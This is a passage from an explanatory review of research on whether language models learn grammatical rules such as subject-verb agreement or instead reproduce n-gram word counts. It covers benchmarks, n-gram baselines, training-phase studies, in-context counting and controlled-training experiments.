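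*Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020), a review of such work, concluded that predicting words can teach a network a substantial amount about grammatical subjects, and that LSTMs rely partly on simple heuristics.

### How recent models perform

Models had largely overcome these difficulties with English agreement by 2025. Jumelet and colleagues tested 42 models from 2024 and 2025 on 128,321 pairs in 101 languages, covering agreement in number, person and gender. The best models scored over 99% in English. The two leaders, Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters and Google's Gemma 3 with 27 billion, each averaged 90.2% across all languages. In the least common 60% of languages, Llama 3 scored 81% and Gemma 3 scored 78%.

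A mismatch between subject and verb is not an error in every language, which makes it hard to build such a test automatically. In Turkish text, 84% of plural subjects that come before their verb take a singular verb. A test based on English agreement rules would wrongly penalize a model for preferring the singular. Jumelet and colleagues therefore measured how consistently verbs agree in each language's annotated texts, and left out the types of agreement that were clearly optional.

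They also examined what affects a model's certainty, defined as the difference in log probability between the two sentences. Certainty fell when an intervening noun differed in number from the subject and rose when it matched. Greater distance between subject and verb did not lower certainty after they controlled for the other factors. This is some evidence against a list of rules with gaps, since long distances provide fewer examples to learn the entries from. The effect of intervening nouns shows that even strong models don't compute agreement from the subject alone.

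### When a word counter passes the test

In *Overestimation of Syntactic Representation in Neural Language Models*, Kodner and Gupta (2020) raise the more basic objection that passing a test is no evidence of syntax if a model without syntax can pass it too. They demonstrate the problem on a 2019 study by Grusha Prasad, Marten van Schijndel and Tal Linzen, which tested relative clauses rather than agreement.

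Prasad and colleagues adapted a method from psychology called priming. After people hear sentences with a certain structure, they expect more of them. To imitate this, the researchers measured a network's surprisal (its negative log probability) on 50 test sentences of one type, trained the network a little further on 20 sentences, and measured again. The fall in surprisal is the adaptation effect. They used seven types of sentence, including object relatives such as "The cake that the baker baked impressed the customers" and subject relatives such as "The baker that baked the cake impressed the customers". Across 75 LSTMs, the effect was larger when the extra training and the test used the same type. They took this as evidence that the networks represented the structures.

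Kodner and Gupta repeated the experiment with n-gram models, which count sequences of up to four words and can't represent a relative clause. The same-type effect was still larger for six of the seven types. They then returned to the original LSTMs and scrambled the words of each extra training sentence, which destroyed its structure but kept its vocabulary. The same-type effect was again larger for six of the seven.

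They suggest two causes. Object relatives often contain the word pair "that the", which never occurs in the subject relatives, so word order reveals the type. All the sentences also had to make sense, so the verbs that suited object relatives were probably used in similar ways in the training text.

Both baselines produced weaker effects than the original networks, which could be used to defend the original conclusion. Kodner and Gupta answer that the original study counted any significant difference as success, whatever its size, so Prasad and colleagues could have drawn the same conclusion from the baselines' results. This is a sound criticism of the test, but it doesn't show that word order and vocabulary account for the whole effect, which Kodner and Gupta offer only as a hypothesis.

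The n-gram result is the stronger of the two because the LSTMs in the other baseline were trained on normal text before the scrambled sentences, and may well have learned some syntax from it. The scrambling shows only that the extra training sentences don't need structure to produce the effect.

Marvin and Linzen's agreement test holds up against this objection, since their 5-gram model scored 50% wherever other words separated subject and verb. But on their sentences with "ever", the model scored 6% on one template and 60% on another. Both scores probably arose because some word pairs happened to be more frequent than others. The same dataset can contain both sound and unsound tests, so researchers have to run a baseline on each test.

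Kodner and Gupta's more radical remedy is to test models on practical tasks, such as answering questions, that require correct parsing. A model that succeeds "may as well have induced syntactic structure from a practical standpoint". Such a test might be enough for engineering purposes, but it leaves open what the model computes.

### Measuring what word counts can solve

Güven, Rogers and colleagues (2026) designed *BLiMPPI*, a set of 12,866 minimal pairs in 33 languages, with an n-gram baseline. The pairs test negative polarity items, words like "anymore" and "ever" that need a negative or similar context. For example, "She does not drink milk anymore" is grammatical, but "She drinks milk anymore" is not. The negation is often close to the word that needs it, so n-gram counts should help identify the grammatical sentence.

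The 5-gram models averaged 63.2%, only moderately above the 50% expected by chance. A model that knew the answer to about a quarter of the pairs and guessed the rest would do equally well. Scores varied widely between languages, from 34.1% in Persian to 89.5% in Finnish, excluding languages with fewer than 100 pairs. A score of 90% from another model would therefore be impressive in Persian but almost uninformative in Finnish, where a 5-gram model scores nearly as high.

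Güven and colleagues kept the pairs that the n-gram model solved and reported them separately. Twelve multilingual models averaged 94.5% on those pairs and 87.7% on the ones the n-gram model got wrong. A model that only followed the 5-gram counts would score zero on the second group, so the counts can't fully explain these models' choices. Still, the models made more errors where the counts gave the wrong answer. Among the Gemma 3 models, the gap between the two groups shrank from 13.1 points at one billion parameters to 2.8 at 27 billion.

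N-gram models do worse when the negation is far away, and so did every neural model that Güven and colleagues evaluated. Distance could make the same pairs difficult for both, even if the neural models use nothing like a 5-gram count. The gap may therefore not be the share of the behaviour that comes from word counts.

### Simple rules for French agreement

An n-gram model is only one alternative to a grammatical explanation. Bingzhi Li, Guillaume Wisniewski and Benoît Crabbé examined others, first in *Are Transformers a Modern Version of ELIZA?* (2021), whose title refers to a 1960s chatbot that matched patterns. They studied the French rule that a past participle agrees with its object if the object comes first. In "les chats que Noûr a adoptés" (the cats that Noûr adopted), "adoptés" is plural because "chats" is plural.

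In a follow-up, *Assessing the Capacity of Transformer to Abstract Syntactic Representations*, Li, Wisniewski and Crabbé (2022) compared participle agreement with subject-verb agreement. They trained a transformer on 90 million words of French Wikipedia and tested it on 68,497 sentences with participle agreement and 27,582 with a relative clause between subject and verb. They also compared the transformer's performance with that of five simple rules.

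| What the verb or participle agrees with | Participle | Subject and verb |
|---|---|---|
| First noun in the sentence | 69.5% | 83.7% |
| Nearest noun | 88.6% | 77.5% |
| Nearest word marked for number | 60.3% | 66.9% |
| Majority of number-marked words so far | 70.0% | 75.9% |
| Noun before the nearest "que" | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| *The transformer* | 94.6% | 98.9% |

For participles, the simple "que" rule beat the transformer, so the transformer's score of 94.6% is no evidence that it does anything more sophisticated. Without that rule, the best remaining rule would have scored 88.6% and the transformer would have looked superior. The comparison therefore depends heavily on which rules the researchers think of.

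Li and colleagues therefore sorted the sentences by how many of the five rules gave the right answer. All five were right for about half the sentences, and none were right for about 1%. When none were right, the transformer still got 73.8% of participles and 94.1% of verbs right, while an LSTM trained on the same text fell below chance. Plurals make up 99% of the participles in this group and 96% of the verbs, so a model that always chose the plural would do even better. But over the whole test the transformer was wrong more often on plurals than on singulars, so a general preference for plurals is unlikely to explain its success.

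Meaning had only a modest influence. When Li and colleagues replaced the content words with random ones of the same category, the transformer's accuracy on verbs fell from 98.9% to 95.5%.

### Frequency and particular words

A rule that referred only to subject and number would work equally well with every verb, but Marvin and Linzen's LSTM was right 100% of the time with "is" and "are" and only 60% with "swims", even when the verb came directly after the subject. Li and colleagues cite two similar results. Wei and colleagues (2021) found that models tend to get agreement right more often for more frequent verb forms, and Lasri and colleagues (2022) found that accuracy declines as sentences become more complex.

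In French, singular verbs are five to ten times as common as plural ones in writing, and the transformer was right on 99.2% of singular participles but only 86.2% of plural ones. This looks like a sign of mere counting. But a learner that tracks the subject imperfectly ought to take frequency into account too. By Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{P(\text{plural}\mid c)}{P(\text{singular}\mid c)}=\frac{P(c\mid\text{plural})}{P(c\mid\text{singular})}\times\frac{P(\text{plural})}{P(\text{singular})}$$

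Suppose the context $c$ favours a plural by five to one, but singulars are ten times as common as plurals. The odds of a plural are then one to two, so the learner chooses the singular even though it has interpreted the evidence about the subject correctly. Errors that favour the more frequent form are therefore evidence against a rule that ignores frequency, but not against every rule that uses the subject. Li and colleagues add that singulars also dominate the easiest sentences in their test, which might account for part of the difference.

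Jumelet and colleagues found that models did worse when the correct verb form was split into more tokens than the incorrect one. Neither a grammar nor counts of whole words would predict this effect.

Comparing only two verb forms can also mislead. Newman and colleagues (2021), as summarised by Li and colleagues, point out that a model might rank "is" above "are" but still assign most of its probability to other verbs with the wrong number. It would then pass the minimal-pair test but often produce errors when writing freely. A fuller test would compare the total probability of all singular verbs with that of all plural verbs.

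### Syntax as a shortcut

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning the Wrong Lessons* that a model can also use syntax itself as a shortcut. They define a syntactic template as a frequent sequence of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. In their opening example, a model answers "France" both to "Where is Paris located?" and to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same sequence of parts of speech but no meaning.

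To study this in a controlled setting, they fine-tuned OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on facts from Wikipedia. Each subject area had its own template. Facts about countries, for instance, always took the form "(subject) is generally understood to have a fundamental association with (object)". They then asked the models for the same facts, using both the template learned for those facts and one from another subject area.

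The models answered correctly 92% to 94% of the time with the familiar template, but only 40% to 51% of the time with the template from another subject area. Replacing words in the familiar template with their opposites still left accuracy at 90% or more. The models had evidently learned to associate a sentence's form with a subject area, and that association could outweigh the sentence's meaning.

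It is less clear that the models responded to parts of speech. When Shaib and colleagues filled the familiar template with random words that had the same parts of speech, accuracy fell to between 13% and 24%. A model that relied only on the sequence of parts of speech would have done as well as before. The template was also useful in training, because the wording of the training data was deliberately neutral and the template was the main indication of which fact a question was about.

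Shaib and colleagues looked for the same effect in models they had not fine-tuned themselves. The task was to classify the sentiment of tweets, with synonyms substituted into the instructions. OLMo 2 scored 85% on familiar templates and 48% on others, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 69% and 36%. The researchers call the GPT-4o result speculative because they don't know whether its training included this data. For both models, they classed a template as familiar for a given item if the model had answered correctly with the template's original wording. A model that failed with the original wording will probably fail with a synonym too, so part of the drop comes from how they sorted the items.

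The fine-tuning experiment shows that evidence of a model using syntax is not enough to conclude that it uses the syntax a linguist would consider relevant. A rule that links a sequence of word classes to a subject area uses grammatical categories, so an explanation that cites it is linguistic, and may even be faithful. But the rule is bad, because it fails when someone asks about a country in a sentence form that the model has learned for music.

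### What output can rule out

Behavioural tests are strongest when they rule out an explanation. If a rule gives "is" and the model prefers "are", the model is not following that rule alone, however it works internally. The transformer chose the right verb in about 253 of the 269 French sentences where none of the five simple rules did. None of those rules can explain this result alone, and neither can a majority vote among them.

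A rule that isn't on the list might still explain the results. One of the hardest test sentences is about men whom the speaker has posted on a road that the king must follow. Both relative clauses begin with "que". Matching the verb to the noun before the nearest "que", "road", gives the wrong form, but matching it to the noun before the first "que", "men", gives the right one. Someone could add that rule to the list, which can keep growing, like the list of rules with gaps. Tests with invented words or specially designed training text rule out many candidate rules at once, but they can't rule out all of them.

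A low score is weak evidence that a model lacks the grammatical concept being tested. People chose the wrong verb in 15% of Marvin and Linzen's sentences with an object relative clause, but this does not show that English speakers lack the concept of a subject. A model may likewise represent the subject's number but choose the wrong verb because that verb is more frequent or agrees with a nearby noun.

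A model's correct answers also don't show what steps produced them. The transformer handled both kinds of French agreement well, which is compatible with one mechanism for both or a separate one for each. To find out which it used, Li and colleagues set its attention to "que" to zero when it predicted the verb or participle. In sentences where only one simple rule worked, accuracy on participles fell from 76.9% to 32.1%, but accuracy on verbs fell only from 96.8% to 94.1%. This matches French grammar, in which "que" links the participle to its object but has no role in agreement between the main verb and its subject. The intervention doesn't trace a whole circuit, and other words may still pass on information they took from "que" earlier. But it distinguishes between the two explanations, which the model's correct answers alone could not do.

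## How well word-sequence counts reproduce model predictions

Researchers can use ordinary text, rather than specially chosen test sentences, to measure how many of a model's predictions could be read off a table of word-sequence counts. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, found that a simple counting rule has the same top choice as the model for 68% to 79% of tokens, depending on the text. What we can conclude about the model from this agreement depends on how Nguyen chose the rule.

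### Rules that keep, drop or ignore a word

Nguyen makes a rule by doing one of three things to each token of the context: keeping it, dropping it as if it had never been there, or replacing it with a wildcard that any token can match. The result is a pattern, $\alpha$. The rule finds every place in the training text where the pattern occurs, and gives a token $t$ the share of those places where $t$ comes next:

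$$R_\alpha(t)=\frac{\#\{\alpha\,t\}}{\#\{\alpha\,*\}}$$

Here # is a number of occurrences and * stands for any one token. Nguyen calls a rule that keeps only the last few tokens a suffix rule, which is an ordinary n-gram model. The three operations loosely imitate attention. The wildcard replaces words whose identity matters little. For example, "the tired dog" and "the furry dog" would have much the same continuation.

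Dropping a word gives different counts from replacing it with a wildcard. In "The keys to the cabinet", a rule that keeps "keys" and drops the next three words counts what comes directly after "keys". A rule that keeps "keys" and replaces those three words with wildcards counts what comes after "keys" and any three words. This is the rule with gaps from the start of this reference. A rule can also combine the two operations, so keeping "keys" and "cabinet", replacing "to" with a wildcard and dropping "the" gives the pattern "keys", any token, "cabinet".

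The counts in this table are invented. Each word is one token, and "are", "is" and "in" are the only possible continuations.

| Pattern | Occurrences | are | is | in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cabinet | 1,000 | 5% | 65% | 30% |
| the keys to the cabinet | 4 | 25% | 0% | 75% |
| keys | 2,000 | 60% | 2% | 38% |
| keys, any three tokens | 500 | 60% | 15% | 25% |

Suppose a model gives "are" 62%, "is" 8% and "in" 30%. Nguyen measures how far a rule $q$ is from the model's prediction $p$ by the variational distance, which is the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one into the other:

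$$d(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_t|p(t)-q(t)|$$

From top to bottom, the four distances are 0.57, 0.45, 0.08 and 0.07. The rule with three wildcards is closest to the model, and its top prediction, "are", matches the model's.

Suppose a worse model gives "are" 10%, "is" 65% and "in" 25%. The closest rule keeps only "cabinet", at a distance of 0.05. This rule also gives "is" the highest probability, so the counts match this model's top prediction too. The procedure can therefore find a matching rule whether the model gets the verb right or wrong.

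### Choosing the rule afterwards

Nguyen trained a transformer with 160 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4, and tested it on 100 stories held back from training, about 22,000 tokens. For each token, Nguyen found the rule whose prediction was closest to the model's and checked whether the rule and the model had the same top choice. Nguyen compared this with a single back-off rule, which always keeps the longest run of preceding tokens that occurs in the training text, up to a maximum length. The table gives the percentage of tokens on which the top choices agreed.

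| Rules allowed | 1 token of context | 3 tokens | 5 tokens | 7 tokens | Wikipedia, 7 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep, drop or wildcard | 30.0 | 54.3 | 68.8 | 78.0 | 65.0 |
| Keep or drop | 30.0 | 53.1 | 64.8 | 71.1 | 58.3 |
| Suffix rules | 30.0 | 52.2 | 61.5 | 65.6 | 52.8 |
| Back-off | 30.0 | 48.7 | 54.6 | 56.7 | 43.9 |

The Wikipedia results come from a 1.4-billion-parameter model tested on about 20,000 tokens of articles. The higher figures of 79% and 68% come from choosing the rule by a different distance measure, the largest gap in probability on any single token.

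The model's top choice was the actual next word in only 69.6% of cases, so it agreed with the best rule more often than with the stories. But this comparison favours the rules, because Nguyen picked the best rule for each token after seeing the model's prediction, while the next word of a story was fixed in advance.

Back-off chooses among the same suffix rules without using the model's prediction. With seven tokens of context, it reaches 56.7% agreement, against 65.6% for the best suffix rule, so about nine points of the agreement come from choosing the rule with hindsight. The gap on Wikipedia is also about nine points. A better method of choosing might close some of the gap without hindsight, because back-off picks a long match that occurred once over a shorter one that occurred a thousand times. In the invented table, it would use the five-word pattern, which occurred four times, and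 choose "in".

Back-off also matches the model's top choice less often than the actual next word in the text does. On the stories, back-off matches it 56.7% of the time and the actual next word matches it 69.6% of the time. On Wikipedia, the figures are 43.9% and 54.9%.

Allowing rules to drop words or use wildcards adds another 12.4 points to the result for suffix rules. This gain is harder to interpret because Nguyen gives no method for choosing among these rules in advance. With seven tokens of context, there are eight suffix rules (counting the one that uses no context) but several hundred rules altogether, and a longer list is more likely to contain the model's top prediction by chance. In the extreme case Nguyen describes, the set has one rule for every token in the vocabulary, each predicting its own token with certainty. Such a set would always match the model's top prediction without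 describing anything about the model.

Nguyen also reports distances as a safeguard. A rule that is certain of one token is at least 0.5 away from a model that divides its probability equally between two. The average distance to the best rule was 0.381 with suffix rules and 0.274 with all rules. Some of that fall is automatic, since adding rules can never increase the distance to the closest one. The trivial set of rules could not get as close as 0.274 where the model has two or more good options, but the best rule still places over a quarter of its probability differently from the model on average.

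Agreement with the best rule, chosen separately for each token, barely depends on the size of the model. On Wikipedia, going from 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters raised the share of next words that the model got right from 50.0% to 54.9%, but agreement with the best rule only from 63.8% to 65.0%. Agreement with a fixed rule, however, was lower for a larger model. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) compared models' predictions for 3,085 short sentence openings, such as "He hated bees and feared encountering a", with scores from a 5-gram model of Wikipedia. The rank correlation was 0.57 for a model with 70 million parameters and 0.44 for one with 2.8 billion. These findings are compatible because an observer who may pick a new rule for every token can keep finding a close one, even as the model's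 predictions move away from any single rule.

### Description and explanation

Nguyen says the rules describe the model's predictions but do not explain them. A description only requires finding a rule that approximates each prediction once the prediction is known. An explanation would give reasons, so we could use it to predict which rule will fit and when. Nguyen uses "form" for the rule that a prediction resembles and "selection" for the process that picks out that rule, and leaves selection unexplained.

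If a model uses grammar for subject-verb agreement, the grammar would affect which rule is selected as the best fit. After "The keys to the cabinet", the predictions of a model that uses the subject might be closest to those of the rule that keeps "keys" and replaces the next three words with wildcards. After "The man with the keys to the cabinet", the closest rule might keep "man" and replace the next six. "Keys" could matter in the first sentence and "man" in the second because each is the subject, but a list of best-fitting rules, which are made only of word counts, leaves this reason out. A high score is therefore equally compatible with a model that finds the subject every time and one that uses the first noun.

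Nguyen found that when five models trained on the same text in different orders gave similar predictions for a context, some suffix rule usually fitted those predictions well, even if the context was rare in the training text. Agreement between the models therefore helps predict whether a rule will fit, but not which one. The frequency of a context was a weaker guide. Predictions got closer to the full-context counts as contexts became more common, but with a wide scatter.

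Nguyen also speculates that stronger models might apply such rules to classes of words instead of individual words. For example, a wildcard might match only plural nouns, which would make the rule a linguistic one. Improving the counting rules could therefore gradually turn them into a grammar.

### Longer sequences as training proceeds

The counts that best fit a model's predictions change during training. Nguyen found that the small TinyStories model's predictions first moved closer to rules of every length. Later they moved away from rules with four or fewer tokens of context but kept approaching those with six or seven.

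Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, found a similar sequence in a much wider range of models. They examined 1,418 training snapshots of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Most were transformers, but some used Mamba or RWKV, two designs that carry a running memory through the text instead of using attention. For each snapshot, they computed the model's log probability for each of about 78,000 words in sentences absent from the training data. They correlated these with log probabilities from n-gram counts of the training text, for n from 1 to 5.

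The correlation between the models' predictions and single-word frequency peaked first, followed by the correlations with longer sequences in order of length. As the correlation with longer sequences rose, the correlation with shorter ones fell, and it fell further in larger models. The order was the same for every architecture and random start. Michaelov and Levy (2026) report in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* that in Pythia, a family of transformers with public training snapshots, the correlations with two-word and three-word sequences peaked around step 1,000. By then the models had read 2 billion of their 300 billion training tokens.

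Michaelov and colleagues also predicted each model's log probabilities from a combination of the word's frequency, its 5-gram probability, and its similarity in meaning to the context. At the peak, these accounted for 86% to 98% of the variance, depending on the model. The share then fell, but it never went below half after the first few dozen steps (slightly more in the two smallest models).

The 98% figure is easy to misread because the fit was best when the influence of word frequency was greatest. This means that the counts best reproduce the predictions of models that have learned little except which words are common. The fit fell most in the largest models, which Michaelov and colleagues note were by then ahead of the smaller ones on standard benchmarks. They infer that the predictions had come to reflect more complex cues.

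Counts that account for half the variance can also be far off on a single word. Suppose log probabilities, measured in bits, have a variance of 16 across words (an invented figure). If the counts account for half, the remaining variance is 8 and the typical error is $\sqrt{8}\approx 2.8$ bits, a factor of about seven in probability. An error of that size could easily reverse a preference for "are" over "is". Even if the counts accounted for 98%, the typical error would be a factor of about 1.5. Much of the variance is presumably due to differences between common and rare words, while agreement is a choice between two common words in the same context.

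Other abilities develop over the same period. In *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026), Pythia models' preference for the right form of a word began to grow before 100 million tokens and levelled off somewhere between 1 billion and 10 billion, by which point they gave the right form roughly 30 to 35 times the probability of the alternative. The models' resemblance to short n-grams also peaks within that token range. Neighbouring words often determine the form of a word, so n-grams might produce some of this preference. But the timing does not support the idea of an n-gram phase that ends before grammar begins.

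The order in which a model learns about individual verbs is stronger evidence against plain counting. In *Humans and transformer LMs*, Jian and Manning (2026) compared a small GPT-2 model's predictions after verbs of giving, as in "give … to the", with those after verbs of motion, as in "go … to the", across 450 training snapshots. Predictions for the two classes began to differ about 50 steps before predictions for verbs within the same class did. For a second pair of classes, both differences appeared at the same time.

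Unlike the model, a baseline that counted the words following each verb showed the verbs of giving first diverging one by one, then becoming similar only as more data accumulated. The model evidently did not begin by storing facts about single verbs. However, the baseline kept separate counts for every verb, and a method that pooled counts for similar verbs might also have separated the classes early. *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026) reports a similar order of learning on artificial grammars, where models treated a broad category as uniform before they distinguished its subcategories.

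### Counting within the prompt

A model could also count sequences in the text it has just been given. *In-Context Language Learning* (Akyürek, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested this with artificial languages. A random machine with a few hidden states generated each language, and its current state determined which symbols could come next. Each prompt contained 10 to 20 strings from one language. The test languages were new to the model, so it could learn about them only from the prompt.

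Akyürek and colleagues compared the predictions of a 12-layer transformer with several alternatives, using the same distance as Nguyen. The predictions were closest, at a distance of 0.16, to those of a small network trained to combine the frequencies of one-, two- and three-symbol sequences. They were 0.21 from a 3-gram model of the prompt, 0.31 from an algorithm for reconstructing the hidden machine, and 0.36 from the true probabilities of the language. A two-layer transformer's predictions were closer to 2-gram counts (0.20) than to 3-gram counts (0.25).

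They also looked inside an eight-layer model with one attention head per layer. The heads in layers 2 and 3 attended to the preceding symbol, which made the last two symbols available to later layers. The head in layer 5 then attended to the symbols that had followed earlier occurrences of the same two symbols. It did not seem to favour symbols that the machine had produced in the same hidden state.

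The heads could use these attention patterns to count, but Akyürek and colleagues acknowledge that the patterns don't show that they do. They therefore trained probes, small classifiers that read a property from a model's internal states. The probes recovered the frequencies of two- and three-symbol sequences more accurately from transformers than from other kinds of network. They also detected more accurately from transformers whether two positions shared a hidden state of the machine, so the transformers may have encoded more than counts.

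D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, give a formula for this kind of counting. An induction head is an attention head that, with help from an earlier layer, finds places in the prompt that resemble the current one and copies what came next. D'Angelo and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer can compute the following, shown here in its simplest form:

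$$P(t)=\frac{\sum_{s:\,x_s=t}e^{\beta m_s}}{\sum_{s}e^{\beta m_s}}$$

Here $s$ runs over earlier positions in the prompt, $x_s$ is the token at position $s$, and $m_s$ is the number of tokens just before $s$ that match the tokens at the end of the prompt, place by place. Suppose the comparison covers two tokens and $e^\beta=10$. A position where both match then has a weight of 100, a position with one match has 10, and a position with none has 1. When $\beta$ is very large, only exact matches matter and the formula is plain n-gram counting. When $\beta$ is smaller, partial matches also count, which helps where exact ones are rare. A partial match may skip the most recent token, and it then works like one of Nguyen's wildcards, except that the counts come from the prompt instead of the training text.

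D'Angelo and colleagues trained transformers on sequences in which each token depended on the two before it. The trained models' predictions and attention both followed the theory. Heads in the first layer copied the two preceding tokens, and the second layer spread its attention over full and partial matches. In one task, where contexts that ended in the same token tended to have similar continuations, a version of the formula with only two adjustable numbers predicted as well as the fully trained models.

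This is an explanation in Nguyen's sense because the formula fixes the weight of every pattern before anyone sees the prediction. Its intermediate steps also correspond to the attention weights, so it meets much of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's standard for explanatory faithfulness. But the only thing to learn from the sequences was how each token depended on the previous two. Akyürek and colleagues used languages with a hidden structure, and the transformer's predictions were still closer to those based on counts than to the true probabilities.

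*Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) suggests why shorter sequences come first. It shows mathematically, for the same kind of task, that solutions using shorter n-grams than the task requires are near-stationary points of the training loss. At such a point the loss is almost flat in every direction, so training can stay there for a long time before moving on to longer sequences.

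### Why a model that uses grammar would also match the counts

A language model and a table of counts both estimate the probability of the next token in text like the training text. If a context is common enough, the estimate from its counts is close to the true probability. Training also moves the model's estimate towards that probability, whatever mechanism the model uses. Agreement on common contexts is therefore a sign that both are accurate. Cases where the counts are missing or misleading are more informative, such as the pairs that Güven and colleagues' n-gram baseline got wrong.

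Grammar also produces the counts. In an invented sample of 1,000 sentences where "is" or "are" follows "cabinet", the subject is singular in 900, often "cabinet" itself, and plural in 100. A model that always identifies the subject writes "is" 900 times and "are" 100 times. The bigram rule predicts "is" every time, so it matches the model in 90% of the sentences, although the model doesn't use the bigram. The mismatches are all in sentences with a plural subject, such as the one about the keys. Such cases would make up a tiny fraction of the tokens in ordinary text, so an overall score like Nguyen's would hardly change if the rules got every one of them wrong.

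Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside-Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, studied text generated by a fully known artificial grammar. The grammar has eight symbols and builds each sentence in three levels, splitting every unit into two or three parts at each level. All the regularities in the text come from this grammar, including the frequencies of three-symbol sequences, so Parley could calculate how well a trigram model would do. When the last three symbols form a single unit, the first two leave about two equally likely options for the third. For a model that can't tell whether they form a single unit, the uncertainty is equivalent to about 3.4 equally likely options.

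Parley trained transformers to predict the last symbol of a sentence. Their error levelled off first at the value calculated for a choice among 3.4 options, then at the value for two. It then fell to the error of an ideal parser given two levels of the grammar, and finally to that of one given all three. Probes found the grammar's hidden units in the model's internal states at the corresponding stages. The same network thus went from matching trigram statistics to using the structure that generates them. Those statistics still describe the language, so the finished model's predictions should still correlate with them.

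Michaelov and Levy found another example in human readers when they correlated n-gram probabilities with the eye movements of 470 people reading 55 short passages. Word frequency and two-word sequences predicted reading times better than longer sequences did. Pythia models also predicted reading times best at around the stage of training when the models most resembled short n-grams. Michaelov and Levy suggest that readers often move their eyes on before they have fully put the sentence together. Reading time is a different measure from verb choice, but it followed the counts even though these readers knew English grammar.

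Close agreement with counts therefore shows only that counting could have produced much of a model's output on ordinary text. To establish that it did, researchers need to find the counting inside the model. Chang and Bergen's *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) looks for parts of a transformer that predict the next token from the current one alone. Michaelov and colleagues report that Chang and Bergen found such parts in Pythia models, and that these parts last throughout training but become less effective and less distinct. After "cabinet", such a part would presumably favour "is", so the model would prefer "are" only if its other parts outweighed it.

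## Experiments that control what a model learns from

A model trained on web text has seen most common nouns with most common verbs, so some count of words occurring together could explain nearly every correct answer. Researchers can rule out particular counts by controlling the training text. If a noun never occurs near "are" in that text, the model can't have predicted "are" from a count of those two words together. The model may still have used other co-occurrences that the experimenter didn't keep out.

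To study how a model acquired a disposition, researchers change the training text, keep the rest of the training the same and compare the finished models. They can then work out what text was sufficient or necessary for a model to prefer "are" after "The hinges on the cabinet", but not how the model computes that preference. If the model never saw "hinges" with any verb during training, it can't have stored the combination "hinges are", but it might have matched the verb to the subject, matched it to the first noun, or treated "hinges" like a more familiar noun.

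### A new word whose number appears only in pictures

Studdiford and Misra (2026), in *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, removed all evidence of grammatical number from the text. They used two versions of Qwen3-VL, with 2 and 4 billion parameters, which accept pictures as well as text. They added two tokens to the vocabulary, "wug" and "wugs", and froze every weight except the embeddings of these two. Each word was a single token, so the model had no access to the "-s". Both embeddings started as the average embedding of 28 singular nouns and their plurals, plus random noise, which favoured neither singular nor plural.

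In the picture condition, Studdiford and Misra trained the model on 30 captioned images. Each image showed one invented creature for "wug" or two for "wugs". Apart from the noun, the captions were identical ("Look at the wug", "Look at the wugs"), with no verb or determiner that showed whether the noun was singular or plural. The text condition had no images, and the wording showed the number, as in "One wug" and "Several wugs". They repeated the training from 50 random starts in each condition.

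The test sentences had the form "The (adjective) wugs near the (noun)", followed by a singular or plural verb. There were 2,800 pairs, 700 each with zero, one, two and three attractors. A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would get every sentence with an attractor wrong.

Both models beat chance (50%) in both conditions and with every number of attractors. The 2-billion-parameter model averaged 74.4% on the words it had learned from pictures, about what it would score by answering half the sentences correctly and choosing at random in the rest. Accuracy fell as the number of attractors grew, and was noticeably lower than on the same sentences with real nouns as subjects. The effect was smaller but still present when Studdiford and Misra used other pictures, with averages of 67.4% for a different creature and 69.5% for plain pink blobs.

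They also measured where the new embeddings ended up. They averaged the embeddings of 500 singular nouns ($v_{\text{sg}}$) and of their plurals ($v_{\text{pl}}$), and calculated how far each new word had moved along the line between the averages:

$$\text{movement}=(e_{\text{final}}-e_{\text{initial}})\cdot\frac{v_{\text{sg}}-v_{\text{pl}}}{\lVert v_{\text{sg}}-v_{\text{pl}}\rVert}$$

A positive value means the word moved towards the singular nouns. In the smaller model, the values were 0.164 for "wug" and −0.118 for "wugs" after training on pictures, and 0.088 and −0.051 after training on text. The words therefore moved about twice as far when only pictures showed whether they were singular or plural.

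Studdiford and Misra used four intervention methods to find internal changes that switch the verb's number. They did this with sentences containing real nouns, before adding the new words. The same changes generally worked on sentences about wugs. In a regression on the results of three of the methods, there was no significant difference between words learned from pictures and words learned from text ($p=0.65$).

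Two of these methods add a fixed vector just before the verb, which might push the model towards a plural verb whatever the subject is. The other two are better evidence because they copy some of the activity from a sentence about "wugs" into the matching sentence about a "wug", which can work only if the new words themselves change that activity. In a repeat with four more pairs of embeddings, one of the copying methods worked less well for words learned from pictures when the sentence contained attractors.

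### What the frozen model already knew

Studdiford and Misra's experiment tests whether what Qwen3-VL learned about grammatical number is limited to particular nouns. A table of nouns seen with "are" would have no entry for "wugs", and nothing in the captions would supply one. The experiment can't show that agreement could arise without text statistics, because the frozen part of the model had already learned from a vast amount of text, and Studdiford and Misra accept that it learned number mainly from co-occurrence.

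The model had also learned from pictures with text, which presumably linked images of several dogs to the word "dogs". This suggests how a new word could acquire its grammatical number. Both versions of Qwen3-VL use the same vector for a token when they read it and when they predict it. Training made "wugs" more probable after an image of two creatures, where the model would otherwise favour familiar plurals, so its vector probably came to resemble theirs. When "wugs" later appears as a subject, the frozen network reads that vector and treats the word like other plurals. Repeating the experiment on models with separate vectors for reading and predicting would test this explanation, but Studdiford and Misra leave that to future work.

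If it is right, the new word joined its class by similarity, but the model's rule still applies to the class. The rule is linguistic in the sense used here because it refers to number. The pictures, however, show how many creatures there are, which is a matter of meaning. Grammatical number usually matches how many things there are, but "scissors" takes "are" even for one object. A new word like "scissors" could show whether the model relies on grammatical number or on the idea of more than one thing.

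### How predictable a verb's subject is

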